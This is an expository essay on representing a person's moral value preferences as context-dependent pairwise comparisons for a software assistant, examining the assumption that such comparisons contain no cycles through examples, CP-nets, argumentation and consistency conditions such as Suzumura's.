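# Moral value preferences as context-dependent pairwise comparisons, and the assumption that they contain no cycles

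## Values, preferences and orderings

A software agent that acts on a person's behalf regularly faces choices in which that person's values conflict. To choose as the person would want, the agent needs a record of which values the person puts first, and in which situations. This record can be a set of comparisons between two values at a time, such as privacy before recognition or security before pleasure. The agent's designer then has to decide whether the comparisons may form a cycle.

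*Elessar* (Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example, a hypothetical phone assistant called Gimli that can share its user's location with everyone, with friends, with whoever is present, or with particular people. Its user Frank is a student who has promised his mother Grace that she will know where he is when he is away from home. He travels to Yale for a mathematics olympiad. If Gimli posts his location publicly, Frank gets the pleasure of using the app and some recognition for being there, but he loses privacy and security. A post to friends only would give him less pleasure and recognition but more privacy and security. Either post would keep his promise to Grace, so the choice depends on how Frank orders the four values.

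### What a value is

Shalom Schwartz developed the values questionnaires that social and cross-cultural psychologists use most. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals, with strong feelings attached. They apply across situations, so honesty matters both at work and among friends, and people use them to judge actions, policies and one another. Each person also orders their values by importance, and the relative importance of the values at stake guides their actions.

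In Milton Rokeach's older definition, a value is an enduring belief that some way of behaving, or some end state, is preferable to its opposite. *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) quotes this definition alongside nine others. Schwartz drops the ways of behaving, for which he finds no conceptual or empirical support. This difference matters little for Frank, whose security and recognition are end states on Rokeach's account too. On both accounts, a value is broader than a wish about one post on one afternoon.

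### Preferring a value and preferring an action

A value preference puts one value before another, and an action preference puts one course of action before another. The two are easy to confuse because people mostly encounter their values when deciding what to do. But an action usually affects more than one value. Schwartz's example is churchgoing, which may serve a person's tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. So we can know that someone puts tradition before stimulation without knowing whether she will go to church.

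Frank's value preference doesn't determine which action he prefers, even when only two values matter. Suppose that at the olympiad he puts recognition before privacy, and Gimli can post either publicly or to friends. If nearly all the people whose recognition Frank wants are already friends, a public post adds a little recognition but gives up a good deal of privacy, so he may well prefer the post to friends. If they are strangers, he may prefer the public post, even though his value preference is the same.

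"Recognition before privacy" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports two strong readings from the philosopher James Griffin. On the first, which he calls trumping, any amount of the first value is worth more than any amount of the second, so Gimli should post publicly even for a single extra admirer. On the weaker one, discontinuity, any amount of recognition outranks further privacy as long as Frank already has enough privacy, so Gimli would have to know how much is enough. On the everyday reading, recognition only counts for more, and a large loss of privacy can still outweigh a small gain in recognition.

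The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes models that separate a ranking of priorities from the preferences among options based on it. In its example, Alice is buying a house and cares about cost first, then quality, then neighbourhood. Two houses are both within her budget and both of poor quality, but only one is in a good neighbourhood, so she prefers that one. Her preference depends on her ranking of the criteria, the facts about each house, and a rule that a later criterion counts only when the earlier ones tie. Under a different rule, the same priorities could lead her to prefer a different house.

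### Why people answer in pairs

Numbers would be more convenient for a program, which could add and compare them directly if Frank gave recognition a 7 and privacy a 4. But Frank would find them harder to give. Ajmeri and colleagues observe that people tend to use discrete preferences rather than payoff tables, and Osman and d'Inverno think people may find it more intuitive to give an ordering, even one that leaves some pairs unranked, than numerical measures. Osman and d'Inverno mention three doctors who agreed that at their hospital justice came first, then avoiding harm, then respect for patients' autonomy, then doing good. The doctors would probably have found it harder to agree on a numerical weight for each value.

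When people do rate values numerically, one person's ratings are hard to compare with another's. Schwartz found that some respondents rate most values as highly important, some keep to the middle of the scale, and others give high ratings to only a few. He therefore corrects for each person's average rating to measure the relative importance of values, because he holds that behaviour is influenced by trade-offs between them. Asking people to compare two values measures relative importance directly.

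There is also a psychological reason to ask people to compare values in pairs. According to Schwartz (2022), people are seldom conscious of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them when an action they are considering has conflicting implications for values they cherish. Asking Frank whether recognition or privacy comes first presents him with such a conflict. How the values are worded still matters. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues conjecture in *What Values should an Agent Align with?* that laypeople thinking about energy policy would find it easier to choose between landscape preservation and energy independence than between security and self-direction.

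Pairwise comparison requires many more questions as the number of values grows. Four values make six pairs, which is manageable. Rokeach's survey has two lists of 18 values, and each list would make 153 pairs. Testing whether the answers change with the situation would require still more questions. Rokeach avoided this by having respondents rank each list from most to least important.

Ranking and rating tasks rule out cycles in advance, although whether people's value preferences contain them should be an open question. A person who must rank 18 values in a list cannot report a cycle, even if her preferences contain one. Neither can a person who rates each value separately, because numbers always have an order. Of the three methods, only pairwise comparison allows a cyclic answer. Schwartz lists ordering by importance as a feature of values, which may be true, but neither ratings nor rankings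 could have shown otherwise.

Pairwise answers also omit information, above all the strength of a preference. If Frank puts both recognition and pleasure before privacy, we can't tell from his answers which of these preferences is stronger. The answers also leave out his reasons. In an example from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person prefers claret to hock because it is better for her health, and another because she likes the taste. The two preferences would be recorded identically, though only the first should change if the medical advice does. Finally, a form with only two boxes for which value comes first has no place for a tie. Someone who holds the two values equal has to tick a box anyway or skip the question, and either way the record is misleading.

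### Three values and some arrows

We can draw Frank's preferences among recognition, pleasure and privacy as a diagram. An arrow from one value to another stands for a strict preference, so an arrow from recognition to privacy means that he puts recognition before privacy and does not put privacy before recognition. An equals sign means that he holds the two values equal, which is called indifference. A blank space means that he has no preference between them and does not hold them equal.

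Indifference and a blank look alike in practice because Frank names no winner in either case, but they have different implications. Suppose he holds recognition and pleasure equal and puts pleasure before privacy. Any consistent ranking then also puts recognition before privacy. If the comparison between recognition and pleasure were blank instead, we couldn't infer how he ranks recognition against privacy.

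A ranking is a set of answers that covers every pair and puts the values in order from first to last, with ties allowed. A partial ordering may have blanks, but its arrows must be consistent with one another. Among other things, they must be transitive, meaning that if arrows lead from one value to a second and from the second to a third, another must lead from the first to the third. A cycle is a chain of arrows that leads back to where it started. The table shows four sets of answers that Frank might give.

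| Frank's answers | Name | Which value comes first |
|---|---|---|
| recognition → privacy, privacy → pleasure, recognition → pleasure | Ranking | Recognition |
| recognition = pleasure, recognition → privacy, pleasure → privacy | Ranking with a tie | Recognition and pleasure together |
| recognition → privacy, pleasure → privacy, blank between recognition and pleasure | Partial ordering | Not privacy; otherwise open |
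| recognition → privacy, privacy → pleasure, pleasure → recognition | Cycle | None |

The partial ordering in the table is the one Ajmeri and colleagues give for Frank at the olympiad. It places both pleasure and recognition before privacy, but does not compare pleasure with recognition.

Frank could easily arrive at this cycle, though it may look perverse, because each answer is sensible when he gives it. He would give up some privacy to let people know that he had reached the olympiad, but not merely for the fun of the app. Yet he does not want to spoil that fun by turning every post into a bid for recognition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that in many such cases, different properties of the things compared decide different pairs.

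Two ideas about values can be mistaken for cycles in a person's preferences. Liscio and colleagues point out that someone might value freedom over safety in general but safety over freedom in a pandemic. Here the order changes between situations, whereas a cycle requires the situation to stay fixed. Schwartz arranges his ten basic values in a circle by similarity. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, have similar motives, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The circle does not show which values a person prefers, so a person can still rank all ten from most to least important.

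### A gap is not a cycle

A set of answers is not a ranking if it contains a gap or a cycle. A gap means that the machine has too few answers, whereas a cycle means that no ranking can satisfy all the answers it has. Calling both "inconsistent preferences" obscures this difference.

Frank's olympiad record has a blank between pleasure and recognition, so three rankings agree with it: pleasure above recognition, recognition above pleasure, or the two tied. One more answer would pick out one of the three. No ranking agrees with all the answers in the cycle. Of the six ways to rank three values without ties, three agree with two of Frank's answers and three agree with only one. Allowing ties does not help, because every answer he gave was strict. Asking about other values does not help either, because the three answers that form the cycle would remain. Frank can have a ranking only if he changes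 or withdraws at least one of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences: those she would close in one particular way if she knew more or thought longer, those she might close in any of several ways, and those she cannot close at all. Its example of the last kind is someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Even a permanent gap can be harmless. Someone who has to pick one of five things, and prefers one of them to all the rest, does not need to rank the other four. A cycle among the top options causes more trouble. If someone has to choose among A, B and C, and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, her preferences give her no guidance, because whichever she picks, she prefers one of the others.

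A missing comparison can also hide a cycle. Suppose Gimli has asked Frank two questions and learned that he puts recognition before privacy and privacy before pleasure. If Gimli's designer assumes transitivity, Gimli will infer that Frank puts recognition before pleasure and skip the third question. This does no harm if Frank's preferences form a ranking. But if he would have chosen pleasure over recognition, Gimli will record a ranking that Frank does not hold, and nothing in the record will reveal the mistake, because Gimli skipped the question that would have exposed the cycle. The absence of cycles from an incomplete record is therefore weak evidence that the person has none.

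Ajmeri and colleagues allow for a user who ranks two values equally, but they assume that preferences within one context contain no cycles, and they leave cyclic preferences to future work. What does this assumption imply about a person, and what happens to a machine's choices if it is false?

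## A set of comparisons, each tied to a context

To judge the no-cycle assumption, we need the exact form of the record it applies to. Ajmeri and colleagues start from two sets: V, the values that matter in an application, and C, the contexts in which its user may be. For Gimli, V consists of pleasure, privacy, recognition and security. They represent a user's value preferences as a set of tuples, which are short ordered lists:

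{(vⱼ ≻ vₖ, c) | vⱼ, vₖ ∈ V, c ∈ C}

Each tuple consists of a comparison followed by a context. The symbol ≻ stands for strict preference, so (vⱼ ≻ vₖ, c) means that value vⱼ takes priority over value vₖ in context c. In the paper's wording, the assistant prefers vⱼ to vₖ, but the preferences are the user's and the assistant only acts on them.

For Frank at the mathematics olympiad the set has two members:

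{(pleasure ≻ privacy, olympiad), (recognition ≻ privacy, olympiad)}

This record covers two of the six possible pairs and leaves out security. Eight of the 24 ways to rank the four values without ties are consistent with it.

Ajmeri and colleagues state the assumption in one sentence. They allow that a user may prefer two values equally, but within a context they take her preferences to be "mutually consistent" and assume "that there are no cycles". The next sentence is "Handling cyclic preferences is a future direction." They neither argue for the assumption nor define mutual consistency. Their closing discussion of future work covers other problems, such as the exploitation of ethical agents by unethical ones, but not cycles.

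The words "within a context" make the assumption weaker than it may sound. Frank can put recognition before privacy at the olympiad and privacy before recognition at a drug rehabilitation centre without violating it. He can even hold this set:

{(recognition ≻ privacy, olympiad), (privacy ≻ pleasure, library), (pleasure ≻ recognition, hiking)}

The three comparisons would form a cycle if we ignored their contexts, but there is no cycle within any context because each contains only one comparison.

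### What the tuples leave out

A set of this form can record preferences that reverse between contexts. It also allows missing comparisons, since it need not contain a tuple for every pair. Like any list of pairwise answers, it omits the strength of each preference and the person's reasons for it.

Ajmeri and colleagues allow a user to hold two values equal, but their tuples can't record this because they contain only the strict sign ≻. A user who holds pleasure and recognition equal has to leave the pair out, but an omitted pair could also mean that nobody has asked her about it. In a later example, set in Times Square, Ajmeri and colleagues give Frank's pleasure and recognition the same numerical weight, as though he had declared a tie. Adding a second kind of tuple, (v ~ w, c) for "v and w are equal in context c", would be a simple way to remove the ambiguity.

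Each tuple also compares only two values. Frank may be willing to give up privacy for recognition, but not both privacy and security, and no set of these tuples can record that. They also can't record a threshold, such as Frank putting recognition first only until a few hundred people have seen the post.

Finally, the form doesn't connect one context with another. Most people who know that Frank puts recognition before privacy at a mathematics olympiad would guess that he does the same at a chess tournament. Gimli can't infer this from the record, so somebody has to ask Frank again. The survey that Ajmeri and colleagues ran for their simulations describes eight places, from a graduation ceremony to a bar visited with a fake ID, and five kinds of company: none, a co-worker, family, a friend or a crowd. Those make 40 contexts with six pairs of values in each, so a complete record would need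 240 answers from every user.

### Overlapping contexts

Ajmeri and colleagues define a context as a place, the people present and what everyone is doing. They describe places by conditions (such as rain), activities (such as hiking), social interaction and time (such as late at night). The context changes when any of these changes. When Frank's uncle Harold joins him in Times Square, Frank is in a new context although he has not moved. They leave the question of how a phone would detect all this from its sensors outside the paper's scope.

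We can turn such descriptions into the set C in two ways. One is to let each context fix every attribute, as in "at a conference, with family, listening to a talk, in the afternoon". Any situation then falls under exactly one context, but the number of contexts multiplies with each attribute we add. The other is to use broad labels such as "at a conference" and "with family", which need far fewer answers and are closer to how people talk about their priorities. But these labels overlap. "Olympiad" is a broad label too, because it doesn't specify who is with Frank. Ajmeri and colleagues write of "the context" an assistant is in, as if there were always just one, and give no rule for a situation that falls under two.

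Suppose that Frank has given Gimli these answers:

- at a conference: recognition ≻ privacy, privacy ≻ security
- with family: security ≻ recognition

Both sets are reasonable. At a conference, Frank wants people to notice him, but he doesn't want the organisers to track his movements, even for safety. With his family, he cares more about everyone's safety than about attention. Neither set contains a cycle, so Frank meets the assumption in each context. When Grace comes with him to a conference, both labels apply, and if Gimli uses all three answers, it gets the cycle recognition ≻ privacy ≻ security ≻ recognition.

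Gimli could easily miss this. The two sets have no pair of values in common, so a program that looked for pairs on which they disagree would find none. Checking contexts two at a time is also not enough. For example, a person might have recognition ≻ privacy at a conference, privacy ≻ pleasure late at night, and pleasure ≻ recognition with friends. Any two of these comparisons are compatible, but all three apply late at night at a conference with friends, and together they form a cycle. In general, the combined comparisons are free of cycles exactly when one ranking of the values agrees with every set that applies. The 2020 assumption guarantees a ranking for each set, but not one ranking that fits them all.

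A familiar rule for such conflicts is to give priority to the more specific context. This works in Liscio and colleagues' example of a person who puts freedom before safety except in a pandemic, because a pandemic is a special case of life in general. But neither "with family" nor "at a conference" is a special case of the other. We could instead rank the contexts, giving company priority over place. Gimli would then keep security ≻ recognition and have to give up one of the conference answers, but the ranking would not determine which, because neither directly contradicts the family answer. We could also treat a conference with family as a separate context and ask Frank the questions again for it.

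Given the third possibility, Frank may not have cyclic preferences at all. He has said what he puts first at conferences and what he puts first with his family, probably with typical cases of each in mind. If Gimli asked him about a conference he attended with his mother, he might well give three answers that form a ranking. The cycle came from combining answers about different contexts, so it isn't evidence that his preferences would form a cycle within a single context.

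### Do priorities change with context?

Tying each comparison to a context is useful only if people's priorities change from one context to another. The evidence that they do is less direct than one would expect for something that seems so obvious, because people can act differently in two situations even if their priorities are the same in both.

Ajmeri and colleagues report the answers of one of the 58 students in their survey. This student would share their location with everyone when at a graduation ceremony with family, and with no one when at a conference with co-workers. In the accompanying table of utilities, pleasure and recognition score 1 and privacy 0 at the graduation, while privacy scores 1 and the other values 0 at the conference. The scores reverse between the two contexts, but the student chose only the sharing policies, and the researchers set the scores to fit those choices.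 The student could have made the same choices with a single, steady ordering of values, since a graduation is a public event at which a post gives away hardly any privacy.

Liscio and colleagues state that people prioritise values differently in different contexts, citing earlier work. Their own experiments instead test which values are relevant in a context. Six annotators read the opinions that Dutch citizens had given in two public consultations, one on lifting COVID-19 restrictions and one on local energy policy, and drew up a list of values for each. Two policy experts, who did not know which list each value came from, then rated each value by how much it would help a policymaker to know citizens' preferences about it. On COVID-19, they rated the COVID-19 values well above the energy values and above Schwartz's general ones, and on energy policy they rated the energy values highest by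 a similarly large margin. There were only two raters, but the differences were statistically significant.

The definition of the tuples uses one set V for all contexts, so it does not account for this result. If the relevant values differ between contexts, a comparison may be missing because one of the two values is irrelevant to the situation, which is different from a tie or an open question. The meaning of a value can also change between contexts. Liscio and colleagues note that privacy can mean being left alone or having control over information about oneself. Someone who ranks "privacy" first online and last at home may therefore be using the same word for two different things.

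To show that priorities themselves change, a study would have to have the same person compare the same two values in two contexts, more than once in each, to distinguish a reversal from wavering. Neither the location survey nor the experiments of Liscio and colleagues did this. Their pandemic example is still convincing, and if a person's priorities are stable, tying each comparison to a context does no harm beyond adding questions.

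*The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate websites, uses the opposite convention. It takes its values from Schwartz's framework and treats them as goals that do not depend on the task. Only what it calls preferences, such as choosing vegan options or self-service, depend on context. Context therefore affects how an agent applies a value such as universalism, but not the value itself. This convention fits Schwartz's view that values apply across situations, but a designer who adopted it would need another way to record that a person puts safety first only in a pandemic.

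### Orderings in argumentation and norm selection

Other formal work on values mostly begins with an ordering, so the question of cycles does not come up. In *When and How to Violate Norms*, Bench-Capon and Modgil want software agents to be able to break a rule when keeping it would defeat its purpose, as when the bollards that protect people in a park also keep out an ambulance that one of them needs. Their agents weigh arguments for and against each action, and each argument is based on a value that the action would promote or demote. One argument can attack another, but the attack fails if the "audience", their term for an ordering of the values, ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacking argument's value.

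Frank, for example, can act on only one of three arguments: post publicly for recognition, post nothing for privacy, or post to friends for pleasure. Each argument attacks the other two. If he ranks recognition first, privacy second and pleasure third, the argument from recognition defeats the other two and neither defeats it, so Gimli posts publicly. If his comparisons instead form the cycle recognition ≻ privacy ≻ pleasure ≻ recognition, each argument defeats one rival and is defeated by the other. No argument survives, so Gimli has no reason to choose any of the three options.

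The cycles that Bench-Capon and Modgil mention are cycles of attacks among arguments, whereas the 2020 assumption is about cycles of value preferences. They report that the method yields a single, non-empty set of acceptable arguments if there are no cycles "in a single value", meaning cycles of attacks among arguments that all appeal to the same value. An ordering of values cannot break such a cycle, because it ranks none of these arguments above another. If the arguments appeal to different values, the ordering always makes at least one of the attacks fail. The guarantee therefore depends on the value preferences having no cycles, which the word "ordering" already implies.

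Bench-Capon and Modgil do not attach context tags to their audiences, but priorities can still vary with circumstances if the description of the situation is rich enough. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the ant refuses food to a grasshopper who sang all summer, which puts justice before compassion. In the parable of the prodigal son, a father takes back a son who has repented. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest adding features such as repentance to the description, which would serve roughly the same purpose as a context tag. Justice could then come before compassion only when the misbehaviour is repeated.

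*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) uses an ordering of values to choose rules for a whole society. An authority draws its value preferences as a graph, with an arrow from a preferred value to a less preferred one, a plain line between equal values, and no connection between values it cannot compare. This avoids the tuples' problem with ties. The graph must be acyclic, and equal values must have the same relations to all others, so if v₁ equals v₄ and is preferred to v₃, then v₄ must also be preferred to v₃. A coin toss then turns each plain line into an arrow.

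The next step explains why they need the graph to be acyclic. The program gives each value a utility equal to a small random positive number plus the utilities of the values directly below it. It can start from the values with nothing below them and work upwards. If we feed it Frank's cycle, with ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ as the random numbers, we get

u(recognition) = ε₁ + u(privacy)
u(privacy) = ε₂ + u(pleasure)
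u(pleasure) = ε₃ + u(recognition)

Substituting the second and third lines into the first gives u(recognition) = ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + u(recognition). Then ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ would have to add up to zero, which is impossible because all three are positive. So a cycle here leaves the utilities undefined, and the program cannot produce any answer.

Serramia and colleagues tested their program on artificial value preferences, made by randomly assigning each pair of values one of four relations: the first preferred, the second preferred, equal, or unrelated. Their tests with 500 candidate rules used about 15 values. If the four relations were equally likely and each draw was independent, 15 values would contain about 14 cycles of three on average. The paper describes the finished graphs as acyclic but does not explain how cycles were kept out. People do not answer at random, so this average does not estimate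 how often their preferences are cyclic, but it does show that filling in a table pair by pair, without coordinating the answers, will not produce an ordering by luck.

### Conditional preference networks

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, represents preferences that depend on circumstances. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues designed it in *CP-nets* (2004) for people who can say what they prefer under given conditions but cannot put numbers on those preferences. A CP-net describes each possible outcome by several variables. For each variable, the user names its parents, which are the other variables that affect her preference about it. She then ranks the variable's possible settings for each combination of its parents' settings, assuming that everything else stays the same.

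One of their examples is a dinner with two variables, soup and wine. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup whatever the wine. He prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. Soup is therefore the parent of wine, and the network is a single arrow from soup to wine. These few statements are enough to rank all four dinners:

fish and white ≻ fish and red ≻ vegetable and red ≻ vegetable and white

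Boutilier and colleagues restrict most of their paper to acyclic networks, but this differs from the assumption that Ajmeri and colleagues made because it applies to a different graph. The arrows of a CP-net run between variables and represent dependence. An arrow from soup to wine means that the preferred wine depends on the soup, not that the diner prefers soup to wine. A cycle in the network would mean that the preferred wine depends on the soup and the preferred soup depends on the wine. A cyclic preference would be among whole dinners, as when the diner prefers one dinner to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

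Boutilier and colleagues prove that every acyclic CP-net has at least one ranking of the outcomes that is consistent with all its statements. They prove this by constructing such a ranking. In an acyclic network, some variable has no parents, so its settings have a fixed order of preference. They rank all outcomes with its best setting first, then all those with the next best, and so on. Within each group that variable is constant, which leaves a smaller acyclic network, and they repeat the procedure until no variables remain.

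The converse fails, as they show by comparing two cyclic networks, one consistent and one not. We can see the difference at the dinner table. Suppose that the diner wants the wine to match the soup and the soup to match the wine. The dependence runs in a circle, but his preferences are consistent: the two matching dinners are better than the two mismatched ones. Now suppose that he wants the wine to match the soup but the soup to contrast with the wine. With fish soup he prefers white to red, with red wine he prefers fish to vegetable, with vegetable soup he prefers red to white, and with white wine he prefers vegetable to fish. This gives

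fish and white ≻ fish and red ≻ vegetable and red ≻ vegetable and white ≻ fish and white

and no ranking fits.

Ties can cause the same problem even when the network has no cycle. Suppose the diner is indifferent between the soups, all else being equal, but wants white wine with fish and red with vegetable. The only arrow still runs from soup to wine. Fish with white is better than fish with red, which is as good as vegetable with red. Vegetable with red is better than vegetable with white, which is as good as fish with white, so fish with white is better than itself. The theorem covers networks in which every preference is strict. To allow ties safely, Boutilier and colleagues add the condition that if two settings of a variable are tied, preferences about the variables that depend on it must be the same for both.

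Their reasons for keeping to acyclic networks are mostly practical. Such networks had worked well in systems for laying out web pages and medical records, and a designer can often remove a cycle by merging its variables into one. Consistency is harder to check in cyclic networks, and at the time efficient tests existed for only some kinds of them. They also found it hard to think of sensible cyclic examples, because a cycle implies that all the variables in it are equally important, which is rarely true. They concede that merging variables makes the description longer and reasoning slower, and that the best ways to show neighbouring parts of a web page may really depend on each other. In giving these reasons, they do not claim that cyclic preferences are irrational or that people do not have them.

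A CP-net would be a poor way to store Frank's value preferences. Suppose recognition and privacy are two variables, each high or low, and he always prefers more of each. The network then has no arrows, and it doesn't determine whether he would choose high recognition with low privacy or the reverse, which is the choice that "recognition before privacy" settles. Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

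*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless uses CP-nets to model moral judgement. It adds variables for the scenario, such as the place and the reason for an action, and for how people assess it, such as the benefit to the person and the burden on others. It applies the extended CP-nets to queue-jumping at a deli, an airport and a bathroom, using the answers of 301 participants. The place and the reason are a context in much the same sense as in the tuples, but the extended CP-nets model judgements of an action, not comparisons between values. The study also assigned each participant to only one of the three places, so it could not show whether anyone's priorities changed between them.

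### Weights learned from choices

Several works from 2025 and 2026 infer numbers from people's choices instead of asking them to compare values. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a person's value system as a "weak order" over options, a ranking that allows ties. To compute it, they score each option on each value, multiply each score by the person's weight for that value, and add up the results. The definition rules out cycles, and so does the calculation, since the totals are numbers.

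Their running example also shows how much such a ranking can differ from a ranking of values. A driver can take a short route through a congested city centre or a longer one by motorway. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway −2.1 and −1.2. This driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, so the city route totals 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She takes the motorway, although the city route is better on efficiency, the value that matters more to her. They warn that the result depends on the units. If we read the efficiency scores as hours and convert them to minutes, the same weights give −218 for the city route and −253.2 for the motorway, so she would take the city route instead. A tuple such as (efficiency ≻ sustainability, commuting) does not depend on units, but we could not predict her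 route from it.

In this model, a person's weights stay the same in every context. One could learn a separate set for each context, as a numerical counterpart of the tuples, but recent work has focused more on differences between people. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) infers how 388 travellers weigh speed, cost and comfort from their choices between train routes, and groups travellers with similar weights. About 262 of them fall into a group that gives comfort the most weight. The data include income, access to a car, and whether the trip was for commuting, shopping, business or leisure, but this information is used only to interpret the groups after they are learned. Each traveller has only one trip purpose, so the data could not show whether someone puts speed first on the way to work and comfort first on holiday. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies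 with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also learns one value system for each group in a society.

Learning weights also makes cycles harder to notice. If a traveller preferred route A to B, B to C and C to A, no weights could reproduce all three choices. The algorithm would find weights that fit as many as possible, and the remaining choice would look like an ordinary prediction error. A set of tuples would at least preserve all three answers.

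*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), a test of AI models, keeps comparisons tied to a context. Each test case combines two values, each paired with a more superficial preference, with a context c that describes the user's task. To check the material, the researchers told people the task and which value the user preferred, then asked which of two options the user would choose. People picked the option built to serve the preferred value in 182 of 200 answers (91%). So people can readily apply a single comparison within a task when the options differ clearly on the two values. Each question involved only one comparison, though, and a cycle requires several comparisons in the same context.

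## What the no-cycle condition says

The assumption applies within a context, so we can take one context at a time. Fix a context c, keep only the comparisons that carry this tag, and drop the tag. A cycle is then a chain

v₁ ≻ v₂ ≻ … ≻ vₙ ≻ v₁

whose comparisons all belong to the set. The set is acyclic if it contains no such chain of any length, including n = 1 and n = 2.

When n = 1, the chain is v₁ ≻ v₁, which ranks a value above itself. Nobody would say this, but a faulty program could store it, because the definition of the tuples lets vⱼ and vₖ be the same member of V. When n = 2, the chain is A ≻ B together with B ≻ A. Frank could easily produce this by answering the same question differently on two days. The no-cycle condition therefore rules out direct contradictions as well as longer loops, and this is much of what "mutually consistent" would normally mean. Ajmeri and colleagues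 list the two requirements separately, but for strict comparisons the no-cycle condition makes the mutual consistency requirement almost redundant.

A two-step cycle can disappear when a program stores the answers as weak preferences. Economists usually start from weak preference, "at least as good as", written ≽. Gorno and Monteiro (2025), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, define v ≻ w to mean that v ≽ w holds and w ≽ v does not, so A ≻ B and B ≻ A can never both hold. If a programmer loads Frank's two contradictory answers as A ≽ B and B ≽ A, the program will treat him as indifferent between A and B, and no later check for cycles will find the contradiction.

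### Transitivity and completeness

The set {A ≻ B, B ≻ C} is acyclic because no chain of preferences leads back to its start, but it is not transitive because A ≻ C is missing. But a transitive set in which no value is preferred to itself is always acyclic. If it contained the cycle A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, transitivity would require A ≻ C and therefore A ≻ A, which contradicts the condition that no value is preferred to itself.

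The weaker condition makes more sense for a record with gaps. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2023), in *Suzumura consistency and minimal quasi-transitive extensions*, argue that someone who weakly prefers x to y and y to z should not strictly prefer z to x, but may reasonably leave x and z uncompared. It would be odd to call a record of Frank's first two answers defective just because Gimli has not asked the third question.

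A set of comparisons is complete if it covers every pair of values. Completeness and acyclicity are independent. With three values, a single comparison is acyclic but incomplete, and a cycle through all three is complete but not acyclic. For strict comparisons, the two properties together imply transitivity. If A ≻ B and B ≻ C, completeness requires a comparison between A and C, and C ≻ A would close a cycle, so the comparison must be A ≻ C. A complete and acyclic set of strict comparisons is therefore a ranking without ties.

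Completeness also makes cycles easier to find, because any longer cycle then implies a cycle of three. Suppose the set contains the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A. If it also contains C ≻ A, then A, B and C form a cycle; if it contains A ≻ C, then A, C and D do. Singh and Davidov note in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* that a global ranking exists when every triple is transitive. When some comparisons are missing, checking triples is not enough. If Frank has never compared A with C or B with D, no three of these values form a cycle, even though all four do.

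### Ties

Plain acyclicity is too weak once we record ties. Suppose Frank gives these answers:

recognition ~ pleasure, pleasure ~ privacy, recognition ≻ privacy

Only one of these comparisons is strict, so they contain no cycle of strict comparisons. But no ranking fits them, even with ties allowed, because the two ties would rank all three values equally, while the last answer ranks recognition above privacy.

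In 1976 the economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed a condition that rules out this case. The notation v ≽ w means that the record contains either v ≻ w or v ~ w. A record is Suzumura consistent if it has no chain v₁ ≽ v₂ ≽ … ≽ vₙ ≽ v₁ with at least one strict comparison in it. Frank's answers fail because recognition ≻ privacy ~ pleasure ~ recognition is such a chain. A loop made entirely of ties does not violate the condition, and in a record without ties the condition is the same as acyclicity.

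Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, place the condition between acyclicity and transitivity. It is equivalent to transitivity when the record covers every pair. Gorno and Monteiro call it strong acyclicity and prove that it holds exactly when we can add every weak preference that follows from chaining the answers without losing any strict preference. Chaining Frank's two ties gives privacy ≽ recognition, which turns his strict preference for recognition over privacy into a tie.

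The table applies these conditions to five records. Transitivity here means transitivity of ≽. The last column gives the condition that matters for rankings and weights.

| Record for A, B and C | Acyclic | Transitive | Complete | Suzumura consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ≻ C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A ~ B, B ~ C, A ≻ C | Yes | No | Yes | No |
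| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A | No | No | Yes | No |

Sensible people can have preferences that violate Suzumura's condition. Bossert and colleagues retell a thought experiment by R. Duncan Luce, in which each cup of coffee contains 0.1 grams more sugar than the last. Most people cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but they can tell the cup with no sugar from the cup with 10 grams. Someone who likes sweet coffee and ranks indistinguishable cups as equal will therefore be indifferent at each step but strictly prefer the last cup to the first, which creates a cycle with one strict preference. Gorno and Monteiro acknowledge that their condition excludes preferences of this kind. Frank may have such preferences if he values recognition slightly more than pleasure, and pleasure slightly more than privacy, but notices only the difference between recognition and privacy.

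Gimli can avoid the problem by treating "too close to call" as a blank. Frank's record then contains only recognition ≻ privacy, which is consistent with the ranking recognition ≻ pleasure ≻ privacy. Gimli should record a tie only if Frank holds the two values equal.

Ties also give "mutually consistent" something to do. If we read the phrase as Suzumura's condition, it adds exactly what the no-cycle clause lacks.

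### Rankings and weights

For a finite set of values and strict comparisons among them, the following are equivalent:

1. The comparisons are acyclic.
2. Some full ranking of the values agrees with all the comparisons.
3. There are weights such that w(v) > w(u) whenever v ≻ u.

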